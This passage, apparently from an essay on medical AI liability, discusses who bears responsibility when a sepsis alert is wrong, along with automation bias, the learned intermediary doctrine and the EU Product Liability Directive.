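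Suppose heart failure, rather than sepsis, is causing the woman's low blood pressure. The doctor follows the alert, and the extra fluid collects in her lungs. If the override was an adequate safeguard, the doctor bears most of the responsibility for not using it. If the override existed only in name, the case is stronger against the developer, whose program was wrong, and the hospital, which chose the alert threshold and the staffing. FDA clearance would not by itself prove that following the alert was reasonable for this patient.

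If the doctor rejects the wrong alert and the woman recovers, there is normally no injury to sue over. But if she dies of heart failure, her record will show that the doctor dismissed a sepsis warning shortly before her death. The doctor would need to explain what evidence pointed to a heart problem, and may not have had time to write it down. Physicians who advised on the trauma displays worried about this kind of record.

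When an alert appears, the doctor does not know whether it is wrong. If the doctor rejects a correct warning, the patient could die and the record could show that the doctor ignored it, whereas if the doctor follows a wrong one, the record seems to support the decision. Fear of a lawsuit could therefore make doctors rely more on a program without trusting it more.

The developer's liability also depends on how much a doctor can realistically check. Many American states apply the "learned intermediary" doctrine, under which a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor has generally met its duty to warn the patient. The doctrine assumes that the doctor can weigh the warning, which is doubtful if the program calls for treatment within minutes. In Europe, a developer might argue that it had made users aware of automation bias, as Article 14 requires. That may not protect it from a claim under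 the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Patients suing under the directive do not have to prove that the developer was careless, but they must still prove that the alert was defective and caused the injury, which could be difficult if a doctor had approved the treatment.
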